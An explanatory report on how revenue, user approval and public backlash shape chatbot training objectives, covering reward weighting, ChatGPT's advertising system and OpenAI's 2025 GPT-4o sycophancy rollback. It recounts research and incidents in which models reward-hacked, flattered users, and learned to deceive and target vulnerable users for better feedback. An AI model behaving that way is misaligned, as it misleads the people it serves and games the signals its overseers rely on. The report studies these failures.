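# How Public Pressure and Regulation Change What AI Developers Train Their Systems to Do

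## What a training objective is and where outside pressure can reach it

A training objective is what a developer optimises an AI system for during training: the rewards, the weight each reward carries, and the examples the system learns from. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Meta AI choose these objectives themselves, mostly out of public view. People outside the companies try to change them. Users complain, families sue, legislatures pass statutes, regulators obtain settlements, governments make demands, and auditors ask to see records. Developers sometimes respond by training the system differently, and sometimes by adding something around it, such as an age check or a warning, without changing the system itself. These responses can look much the same from outside, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot gets its behaviour.

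### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer adjusts a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no consistent way of responding. It may answer a question or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text.

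Two further stages turn the base model into an assistant, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and OpenAI updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. According to the derivation in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this update has the same form as ordinary training on example text, except that the examples are the model's own responses and each counts in proportion to its score.

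The scores have to come from somewhere. Software can check a sum or run a piece of code, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question about a divorce. That is why, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers use preference data as a proxy. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then trains on these choices until its scores reproduce them. A common formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

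$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that they pick A about 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The judgement behind the score can come from a paid rater following a rulebook, an ordinary user tapping a heart icon, or a written text. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, its behaviour specification (a developer's written statement of how its model should behave). Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model critiques and revises its own responses against the constitution's principles, so that Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone.

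### What the weights do

Developers want several things at once. OpenAI's list includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. In the simplest scheme, training adds the scores together:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from one reward signal and $w_i$ is the weight the developer gives it.

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether her cover letter is ready to send. A flattering answer scores 0.9 on approval and 0.4 on correctness, while a candid answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the candid answer wins, 0.75 to 0.65. If approval has weight $w$ and correctness has weight $1 - w$, the flattering answer scores $0.4 + 0.5w$ and the candid one $0.9 - 0.3w$. The scores are equal at $w = 0.625$. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even if everyone at the company dislikes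 it.

The outcome also depends on the gap between the scores, because each weight is multiplied by that gap. Suppose the developer retrains the approval model on new data and the candid answer now gets 0.3 for approval instead of 0.6. At equal weights, the flattering answer now scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, even though the weights haven't changed. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the scale and reliability of each signal as part of the problem of combining them. The survey also covers a method called Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while holding a separate safety cost under a limit, rather than adding safety to the sum. This difference matters to anyone drafting a rule for chatbots, because a high approval score can make up for a poor safety score in a plain sum, whereas a limit prevents that trade, at least on average.

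Developers seldom publish the weights they use, but Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta did so in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They fixed the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, then trained three otherwise identical chatbots with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. (They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the sum above simplifies what they did, but the weights play the same role.) They then tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts from real users.

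Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, which took the rate from 1.0 to about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores slipped too. The chatbot's tone became bubbly. The most heavily weighted version also learned that farewells attract hearts. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend.

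Han and colleagues found the tolerable weight by trying several, which seems to be normal practice. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, gives three components of its safety reward equal weights because that ratio did best on two benchmarks. So a weight is usually chosen by experiment, and most of the judgement goes into deciding what the experiment should measure.

### Whose purposes the score serves

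In the cover letter example, the applicant's approval is what she rates highly in the moment, and she will probably rate "this is excellent" highly. Her engagement is how much and how often she uses the product, and it goes up if the chatbot keeps offering rewrites and she is still using it at midnight. Her interests are getting an interview and perhaps being able to write the next letter herself. The answer that best serves those interests might be that her second paragraph repeats her CV and should go, but she would read that in twenty seconds and wouldn't give it a heart.

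Users' approval, engagement and interests often move together. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point larger share of hearts in new users' first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that those users were still active in their second week. But the three can also diverge. A warm farewell, for example, pleases the user but ends the conversation. The practical problem is that interests are harder to log than approval or engagement.

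Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes three kinds of training signal, and the distinction is useful even to readers who doubt his larger claim that developers owe users fiduciary duties. Training on signals that track benefit to the user creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit. Relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes something worse if the developer knows the proxy is failing and leaves it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Training on engagement measures tied to retention or revenue puts the developer's own interest directly into the objective.

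The philosophical framework behind this comes from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, two researchers at Google. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate goals and values. As Lange describes it, Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 paper models alignment as an arrangement among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Other discussions have often considered only one person and one machine. Gabriel and Keeling first set out the scheme in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. In the fourth case they list, which Lange calls "Type 4 misalignment", the system serves the developer at the user's expense, for example by manipulating the user towards the developer's goals. A chatbot that kept our applicant polishing until midnight to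 improve the developer's usage figures would be misaligned in this way.

Much public anger at AI companies is about Type 4 cases. But the same list includes systems that favour society at the user's expense, for example by unduly limiting users' freedom for national security. Government pressure can therefore push a developer from one kind of misalignment into another instead of correcting the problem.

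### Five places where pressure can land

When a developer does respond, the response lands in one or more of five places.

| Place | What the developer changes | Does the training objective change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | How much each signal counts, and which signals exist at all | Yes, directly |
| Training data | Example answers, human comparisons, raters' instructions, prompts | Yes, through what the model imitates and what earns a high score |
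| Behaviour specification | The written statement of how the model should behave | Only once the developer trains on the new text |
| Launch tests | What a model must pass before release | Only if a failure sends the developer back to retrain |
| Product safeguards | Age checks, filters, notices, standing instructions to the model | No |

Changes to the training data and changes to the reward weights can partly substitute for each other. Users rarely react to a refusal with a heart, so the Meta reward model gave low scores to refusals even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem.

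The specification is where outsiders can most easily see a change, and also where they can most easily read too much into one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation" and concedes that training may lag behind it. OpenAI usually writes the specification to run up to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic claims a tighter link. Its *Claude’s Constitution* says the text has a crucial role in training, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Both companies also openly leave room for outside pressure. Anthropic explains that its more detailed guidelines can reflect commercial viability, legal constraints and reputation, and OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among three top-level goals. Both also make promises about the objective itself, which don't change a model's weights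 but give critics a commitment to hold the companies to. OpenAI commits to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site, and Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

Launch tests select which models are released. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described test sets, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. A test that can block a release gives the training team much more reason to change the rewards or the data than one that only tracks a number. But launch tests don't necessarily protect anyone, and they can favor models that win user approval, as rewards can. Across ten Meta chatbots, the predicted-heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts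 real users gave. Han and colleagues recommended using the score to screen new models, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

Developers can change product safeguards quickly. They can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model before each conversation, in an evening, as OpenAI did in April 2025 to tone down an over-flattering GPT-4o update before it replaced the model. The model itself stays the same, so anyone who uses it through another app without the safeguard gets the old behaviour. Even so, a safeguard such as a working age check may do more for a child than any change to the model's weights.

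### What would show that an objective changed

The developer's own account is usually the first evidence available, and often the only account of the training itself. It deserves some credence because only insiders know what they changed, but it tends to be vague where precision would help. OpenAI's descriptions of its reward signals omit how heavily each one is weighted. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promises in one line to refine "core training techniques and system prompts", which combines a change to the training objective with a change to the instructions given to the deployed model.

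Better evidence comes from internal documents such as training configurations, instructions to raters, and records of who chose a metric and why. Outsiders see them mainly through lawsuits, investigations and leaks. Lange wants developers to keep audit trails of the basis for decisions that affect users, in a form that independent reviewers or regulators could use. Even a complete record of what the company rewarded would not show what the model learned from it.

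Finding out whether a change in training objective changed a model's behaviour requires measuring that behaviour before and after. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) put 596 prompts to a series of OpenAI models and had GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the models under test, grade the answers against the company's specification. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe caution that they would expect some of this rise, because they judged older models by rules that changed after those models were trained, and that most of the prompts are simple, everyday ones. A bigger difficulty is that a more capable model might follow the rules better under the same rewards, so the rise may not reflect a change in the training objective.

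Meta's experiment was clean because its three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts. Outsiders can't run such an experiment, but they can give identical prompts to the versions from before and after the event, preferably without the product's system prompt, and check whether the timing and direction of any shift fit the developer's account and any documents that have become public.

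## How revenue and user approval pull objectives away from users' interests

AI companies need to earn money, so their training objectives are already under commercial pressure when outside pressure arrives. A chatbot company earns more if more people use its product and keep using it. Users' interests are hard to measure, so the company tracks ratings, active users and return visits instead. It then uses those numbers as a reward signal in training or to choose between candidate models before release. The resulting model has learned to do whatever raises those numbers.

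This influence can stop at any of these points. For example, a company can collect ratings but leave them out of training or give them little weight. Experiments show fairly clearly what users prefer and what models learn from those preferences, but outsiders know much less about how companies use their figures on return visits.

More use also doesn't always mean more revenue. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a reported 35 million of them, about 4%, had a Plus or Pro subscription, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Most of the others paid nothing, and every message they sent used computing power that OpenAI had to pay for. Subscribers on a flat fee also cost more to serve the more they ask. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has good reason to want people to come back and renew, but much less reason to want them to talk for hours. Advertising gives a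 company more reason to want long conversations, because each extra message is a chance to sell something.

### Why a measured task crowds out an unmeasured one

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying workers for the part of a job that an employer can measure may make their work worse overall. In their "multitask" model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The standard example is teaching, where a bonus for test scores leads teachers to spend more time drilling for tests and less time teaching children to think.

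A small version with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Let $t_1$ be the worker's effort on the measured task and $t_2$ her effort on the unmeasured one. She gets satisfaction worth $m$ from each unit of either, plus a bonus $b$ for each unit of the measured task. Her effort costs her

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2$$

where a positive $k$ means that work on one task makes the other harder. She chooses the efforts that maximise $(m+b)t_1 + m t_2 - C$, which gives

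$$t_1 = \frac{m(1-k) + b}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{m(1-k) - kb}{1-k^2}$$

When $m = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, she puts 0.67 into each task without a bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, she puts 1.33 into the measured task and 0.33 into the other. With a bonus of 1, she puts 2 into the measured task and nothing into the other. The measured output is then triple what it was without a bonus, so the bonus looks successful on a dashboard that shows only that output.

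Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best with a weak bonus or even a flat wage. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, who works without the strong incentive. OpenAI's arrangement for advertising in ChatGPT resembles this second remedy.

The model fits a product team with a target for daily users quite closely. It fits the chatbot less well because a neural network doesn't get tired, so $k$ has to be interpreted differently. The chatbot's tasks compete because a reply has to give one verdict, such as whether the applicant's cover letter is ready to send. On many questions, though, the tasks don't compete. A programmer who asks for code is pleased when it runs, so $k$ is negative and rewarding her approval also improves the work. The theory predicts harm only where approval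 and users' interests conflict, and advice about a user's own behaviour is an obvious place to look for such conflicts.

### What people prefer when they ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. The October 2025 preprint of the Stanford-led study had 1,604 participants and reported that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The version published in Science in March 2026 had about 2,400 participants and reported 49%.

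For the comparison, the team collected 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. The voters had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. On the general requests, people endorsed what the asker had done 39% of the time. The models' rate was higher by 47, apparently in percentage points judging from the preprint's charts, which would make it more than double the human rate. However, the human answers came from top-voted Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

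Two experiments tested how affirming AI responses affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the consensus was that the user was in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either affirmed the user or agreed with the consensus. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be either affirming or non-affirming. Compared with those who had the non-affirming chatbot, participants with the affirming one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the reading experiment were two to three times as large.

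In both experiments, participants rated the affirming responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Any one user could miss a 9% gap, but a reward model will learn it if it is consistent. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, $k$ is positive for this kind of question because the reply that earns more approval also leaves the user less inclined to repair a friendship.

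It's not certain that this harms the user. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some may have been in the right, and apologising might not have been better for them. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation and didn't track whether people returned to the chatbot, which is the behaviour a company would count.

### What models learn when approval is the reward

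A preference affects training only when a developer rewards it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is an early demonstration that rewarding user approval can work against users' interests. Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

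A launch test can easily miss this kind of targeting. A test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable 2%, and if it includes one or two of them, the average score will still look good. Williams and Carroll simulated their users, so their results show what training on feedback can produce, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The best-known commercial case is OpenAI's over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

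In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) added competition. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had each trained model compete against its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or misleading claims.

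The results for text feedback were as follows. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
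| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the posts.

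The most quoted numbers from this study are easy to misread. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the run with the 14% rise gained 5.9 points. The percentages are also relative. The largest, a 189% rise in disinformation, means that Qwen went from one false post in 60 to one in 21, which is still a serious increase.

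El and Zou call the result a bargain in which models gain success by giving up honesty, but the table only partly supports that description. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and hardly sold any better. Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. Llama had started with nearly five times Qwen's rate of disinformation, and after training both models were near 5%. Perhaps this audience tolerated about that much disinformation and rewarded other things, but two models are too few to tell. The experiment does establish that using an audience's choices as the only reward does not reliably train a model to be accurate.

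A simulated audience might prefer things that people don't. El and Zou tested one case by showing people pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. Participants picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated figure. Few of the pitches contained false claims, so participants weren't responding to those in particular. Training increased misrepresentation along with whatever they liked about the new pitches.

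### What OpenAI measures

None of these experiments involved a company training a commercial chatbot. In late 2025, however, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI considered how often users came back when it compared versions of ChatGPT, and that it used "user signals" from the product in training. This fits OpenAI's statement that its rewards include whether users like an answer. The evidence doesn't establish how heavily OpenAI weighs return visits, or whether they are part of the reward itself or only affect the choice between finished models. Either use would favor behavior that brings users back, but the reward would affect every training step, while a release decision can only choose among models that have already been trained.

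Another episode from the same months suggests that OpenAI puts ChatGPT's usage ahead of immediate income. On December 2, 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and put the company's resources into improving ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that he postponed advertising, along with shopping and health agents, to do so. Either devotion to users or fear of losing them could explain this choice.

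OpenAI's plans for advertising repeat its commitment not to optimise for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026), Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, set out five principles. She promised that advertising will serve the company's mission, ads won't influence answers, conversations will stay private from advertisers, and users will control how OpenAI uses their data. The fifth principle, "Long-term value", includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

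The promise about time covers only one measure of engagement, so a company could keep it while rewarding return visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT six times a day for two minutes each time spends less time than someone who has one long conversation in the evening, but may well be the more valuable user. The promise also doesn't rule out training on user approval. And "optimize" could refer to training rewards, product experiments or the targets managers set for their teams, which different people decide separately.

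### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT conversation

Altman used to describe advertising as a last resort. At Harvard in 2024, he said that ads tend to misalign the user's incentives with those of the company providing the service, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). By April 2025, leaked internal forecasts had OpenAI earning $1 billion from its free users in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029, as Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) reports. The company began testing ads on February 9, 2026, with logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. It doesn't show ads on more expensive plans or to accounts it knows or predicts belong to minors.

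When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their previous interactions with ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). How much of this information it now uses depends on the user's country and settings. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI uses only the current topic and a few details, such as rough location and device type, unless users opt in to personalised ads.

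In a post on October 21, 2026, OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described how ChatGPT selects ads. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation, identifies needs that an ad might meet, and writes one or more search queries. In their example, someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new range, and the orchestrator searches for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. The system retrieves candidate ads, filters and scores them, and sends the best to an auction. It may also return nothing, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Advertisers don't see the conversation or the query.

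The auction works much like a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what it took to beat the runner-up, so bidders gain nothing by hiding what an ad is worth to them. The highest bid can lose if OpenAI judges another product more relevant. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* adds that OpenAI trained the orchestrator to assess whether an ad would be of value to the user before it considers the advertiser. On this account, user value is a limit that a high bid can't override, like the safety limit in Safe RLHF. How well the limit works depends on how OpenAI measures user value, and some of the available evidence is predicted clicks and purchases, which advertisers also pay for.

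Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports OpenAI's central claim that separate models and code produce the ads and the answers, although both can use the conversation. She also points out that this is the company's own description and that independent evidence is lacking. Buchodi, an outside researcher, has checked a small part of it. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* records network traffic in which ads arrived as distinct items in the data stream, alongside the model's text. One account received six ads in six conversations, each tied to the topic, though sometimes loosely. For example, a question about visiting the Great Wall brought up an offer of Chinese food delivery. Such traffic can confirm that ads and answers are sent separately, but it can't show what OpenAI rewarded when it trained the model that wrote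 the answers.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. On August 31, 2026, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, meaning that recent revenue would total that amount if it continued for a year. OpenAI's revenue from all sources in 2025 was $20 billion. The company had tens of thousands of advertisers and was running ads in more than 40 countries. On October 5, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), it reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and introduced picture-based ads and better tools for measuring whether ads work. The picture ads will first appear while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user, and will be labelled to distinguish them from that image.

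### What the separation leaves open

Separating ads from answers is the kind of job-splitting that Holmström and Milgrom recommended. The orchestrator handles the ads, whose results can be measured in clicks and sales, while the answering model handles the answers, whose quality is hard to measure. If the separation holds, it usefully prevents the crudest way for advertising to corrupt an answer, such as a hot sauce company paying to have its product written into a recipe.

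OpenAI still has an interest in the user asking another question, because advertising revenue is roughly the number of messages multiplied by the ads shown per message and the income per ad. Advertisers currently want to spend more than ChatGPT has room for, according to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*. An agency executive in the article puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day, compared with some 15 billion searches on Google. While demand exceeds supply, each additional message gives OpenAI more ad space to sell.

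OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Where a user's settings allow it, OpenAI can also draw on past chats to choose ads, so a return visit for any purpose can produce a sale. OpenAI's head of ads engineering gave AdExchanger the example of a user who once showed interest in a pair of hiking shoes and, days later, might see an ad for a discount on them while asking how to revise a work email.

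The ad revenue from each extra message is still small. A run rate of $1 billion a year, at 2.5 billion prompts a day, comes to about a tenth of a cent per prompt. At that average, a user who sends ten extra messages every day would bring in around $4 a year. The figure for an American on the free plan is surely higher, because the average includes many people who never see an ad. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI probably has a stronger incentive to keep subscribers than to lengthen conversations, and so to seek approval and return visits more than time spent.

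Advertising also creates a weaker incentive to prolong use on a chatbot than on a social media feed. Most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or for results such as purchases, so an hour of aimless talk may earn OpenAI nothing. OpenAI says it won't show ads in some of the conversations in which people become most attached to a chatbot, such as those about their own mental health. The company can also sell more ads without training the model to keep people talking, though more ads per answer may annoy them. It has begun testing several ads in some responses and has opened the platform to more regulated industries, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads*.

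More worryingly, advertising could affect answers through the model's ordinary training. Suppose OpenAI compares two candidate models and finds that users of one come back more often. The company earns more by releasing that model, even if nobody mentions advertising when choosing it and no advertiser influences an answer. If people come back because the model agrees with them, Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest what they lose. The promise that ads don't influence answers would still be literally true. If the same model also serves paying customers, advertising would have shaped the replies of people who never see an ad, and comparing answers on free and paid accounts wouldn't reveal this.

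A subtler conflict concerns how complete an answer should be. An advertising executive quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* says that a paid placement may have little appeal once the chatbot has named the best options and prices. An ad has more chance of influencing the user if the reply ends with three possibilities and an offer to compare them than if it settles the decision. No published evidence suggests that OpenAI trains for such open-ended replies, but a reward for continued use could produce them unintentionally, much as Meta's reward for hearts produced goodbyes.

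OpenAI also has a commercial interest in being trusted, which works against these pressures. Benji Shomair, its head of monetisation, ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value last, in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The same article gives some evidence that users react to advertising. After Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose by 11% after the game. Some of that increase is what any product would get from a Super Bowl commercial. Still, a company that expects users to leave when they feel manipulated has a reason to hold back, at least where users can notice the manipulation. Users can easily notice a labelled ad, but they may not recognise affirmation as manipulation, since participants in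 the Stanford experiments who got the affirming chatbot trusted it more.

OpenAI uses its own measures to check whether ads are doing damage. In March 2026, it reported that ads had not affected its consumer trust metrics and that users seldom dismissed the ads. It hasn't explained how it measures trust, and if it relies on ratings or surveys, sycophancy would improve the score. In October, it announced outside checks on ad placement. Two advertising verification firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, will assess in a controlled setting whether ads appear in suitable surroundings, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026) reports. These pilots may show advertisers whether their brands are safe there, but they don't cover the rewards used to train ChatGPT's answers.

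## How public backlash changes a chatbot's rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval more weight in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because users complained. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of what it had changed and why its checks had missed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update

Between May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the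 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a weighted sum of rewards can easily go wrong in this way. A new signal takes a share of the total, so the primary signal counts for less even if nobody lowers its weight. Testing each adjustment alone can also hide the danger. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer a lead of 0.3 over a flattering one, and each of three adjustments raises the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer still wins by 0.06 with any two adjustments, but loses by 0.06 with all three. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the balance.

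The new model then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its answers to fixed sets of test prompts looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But the measures in such a test include thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just used the same kind of signal to train the model. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery would therefore do well in the test too.

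Some of the expert testers who chat with each new OpenAI model before release felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague unease.

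The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Many users soon complained on social media. They reported that ChatGPT had praised a business plan for "shit on a stick" and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and being told that her material was "absolutely pivotal". She enjoyed the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

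Late on Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions. By his account, OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The rewards may not have been the only cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, posted that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Still, OpenAI replaced the model as well as the prompt, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

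### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made a long list of promises in its two statements after the rollback. Most of them concerned launch tests.

| Where the change lands | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| Rewards and other training | Refine "core training techniques"; revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily |
| Launch tests | Test for sycophancy; let behaviour problems block a release even if A/B results look good; give expert testers' impressions more weight; add an opt-in trial phase; improve its existing evaluations |
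| Product safeguards and settings | Rewrite system prompts; offer several default personalities; let users correct the model's behaviour during a conversation |

The promise about blocking releases was the most specific, and it reverses the decision OpenAI made in April. If the company had followed this rule then, the testers' unease could have stopped the update. The promise about rewards was weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy for users' interests than a rating given seconds after a compliment, but it's still imperfect, because a person can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes her side.

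Three months later, outsiders still couldn't tell which promises OpenAI had kept. Four former US federal technology officials wrote in the Georgetown brief on July 30 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had told Goldman that a developer trying to train away sycophancy might instead teach the model to avoid it only where it would be obvious. A drop in complaints would therefore be poor evidence that the problem had been fixed.

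### Whether the change lasted

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it said it had scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. This directly changed the training objective, about a hundred days after the rollback. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

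OpenAI compared the model with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so it seems to have done more than undo its mistake. The main reason for caution is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader without improving as much by other standards.

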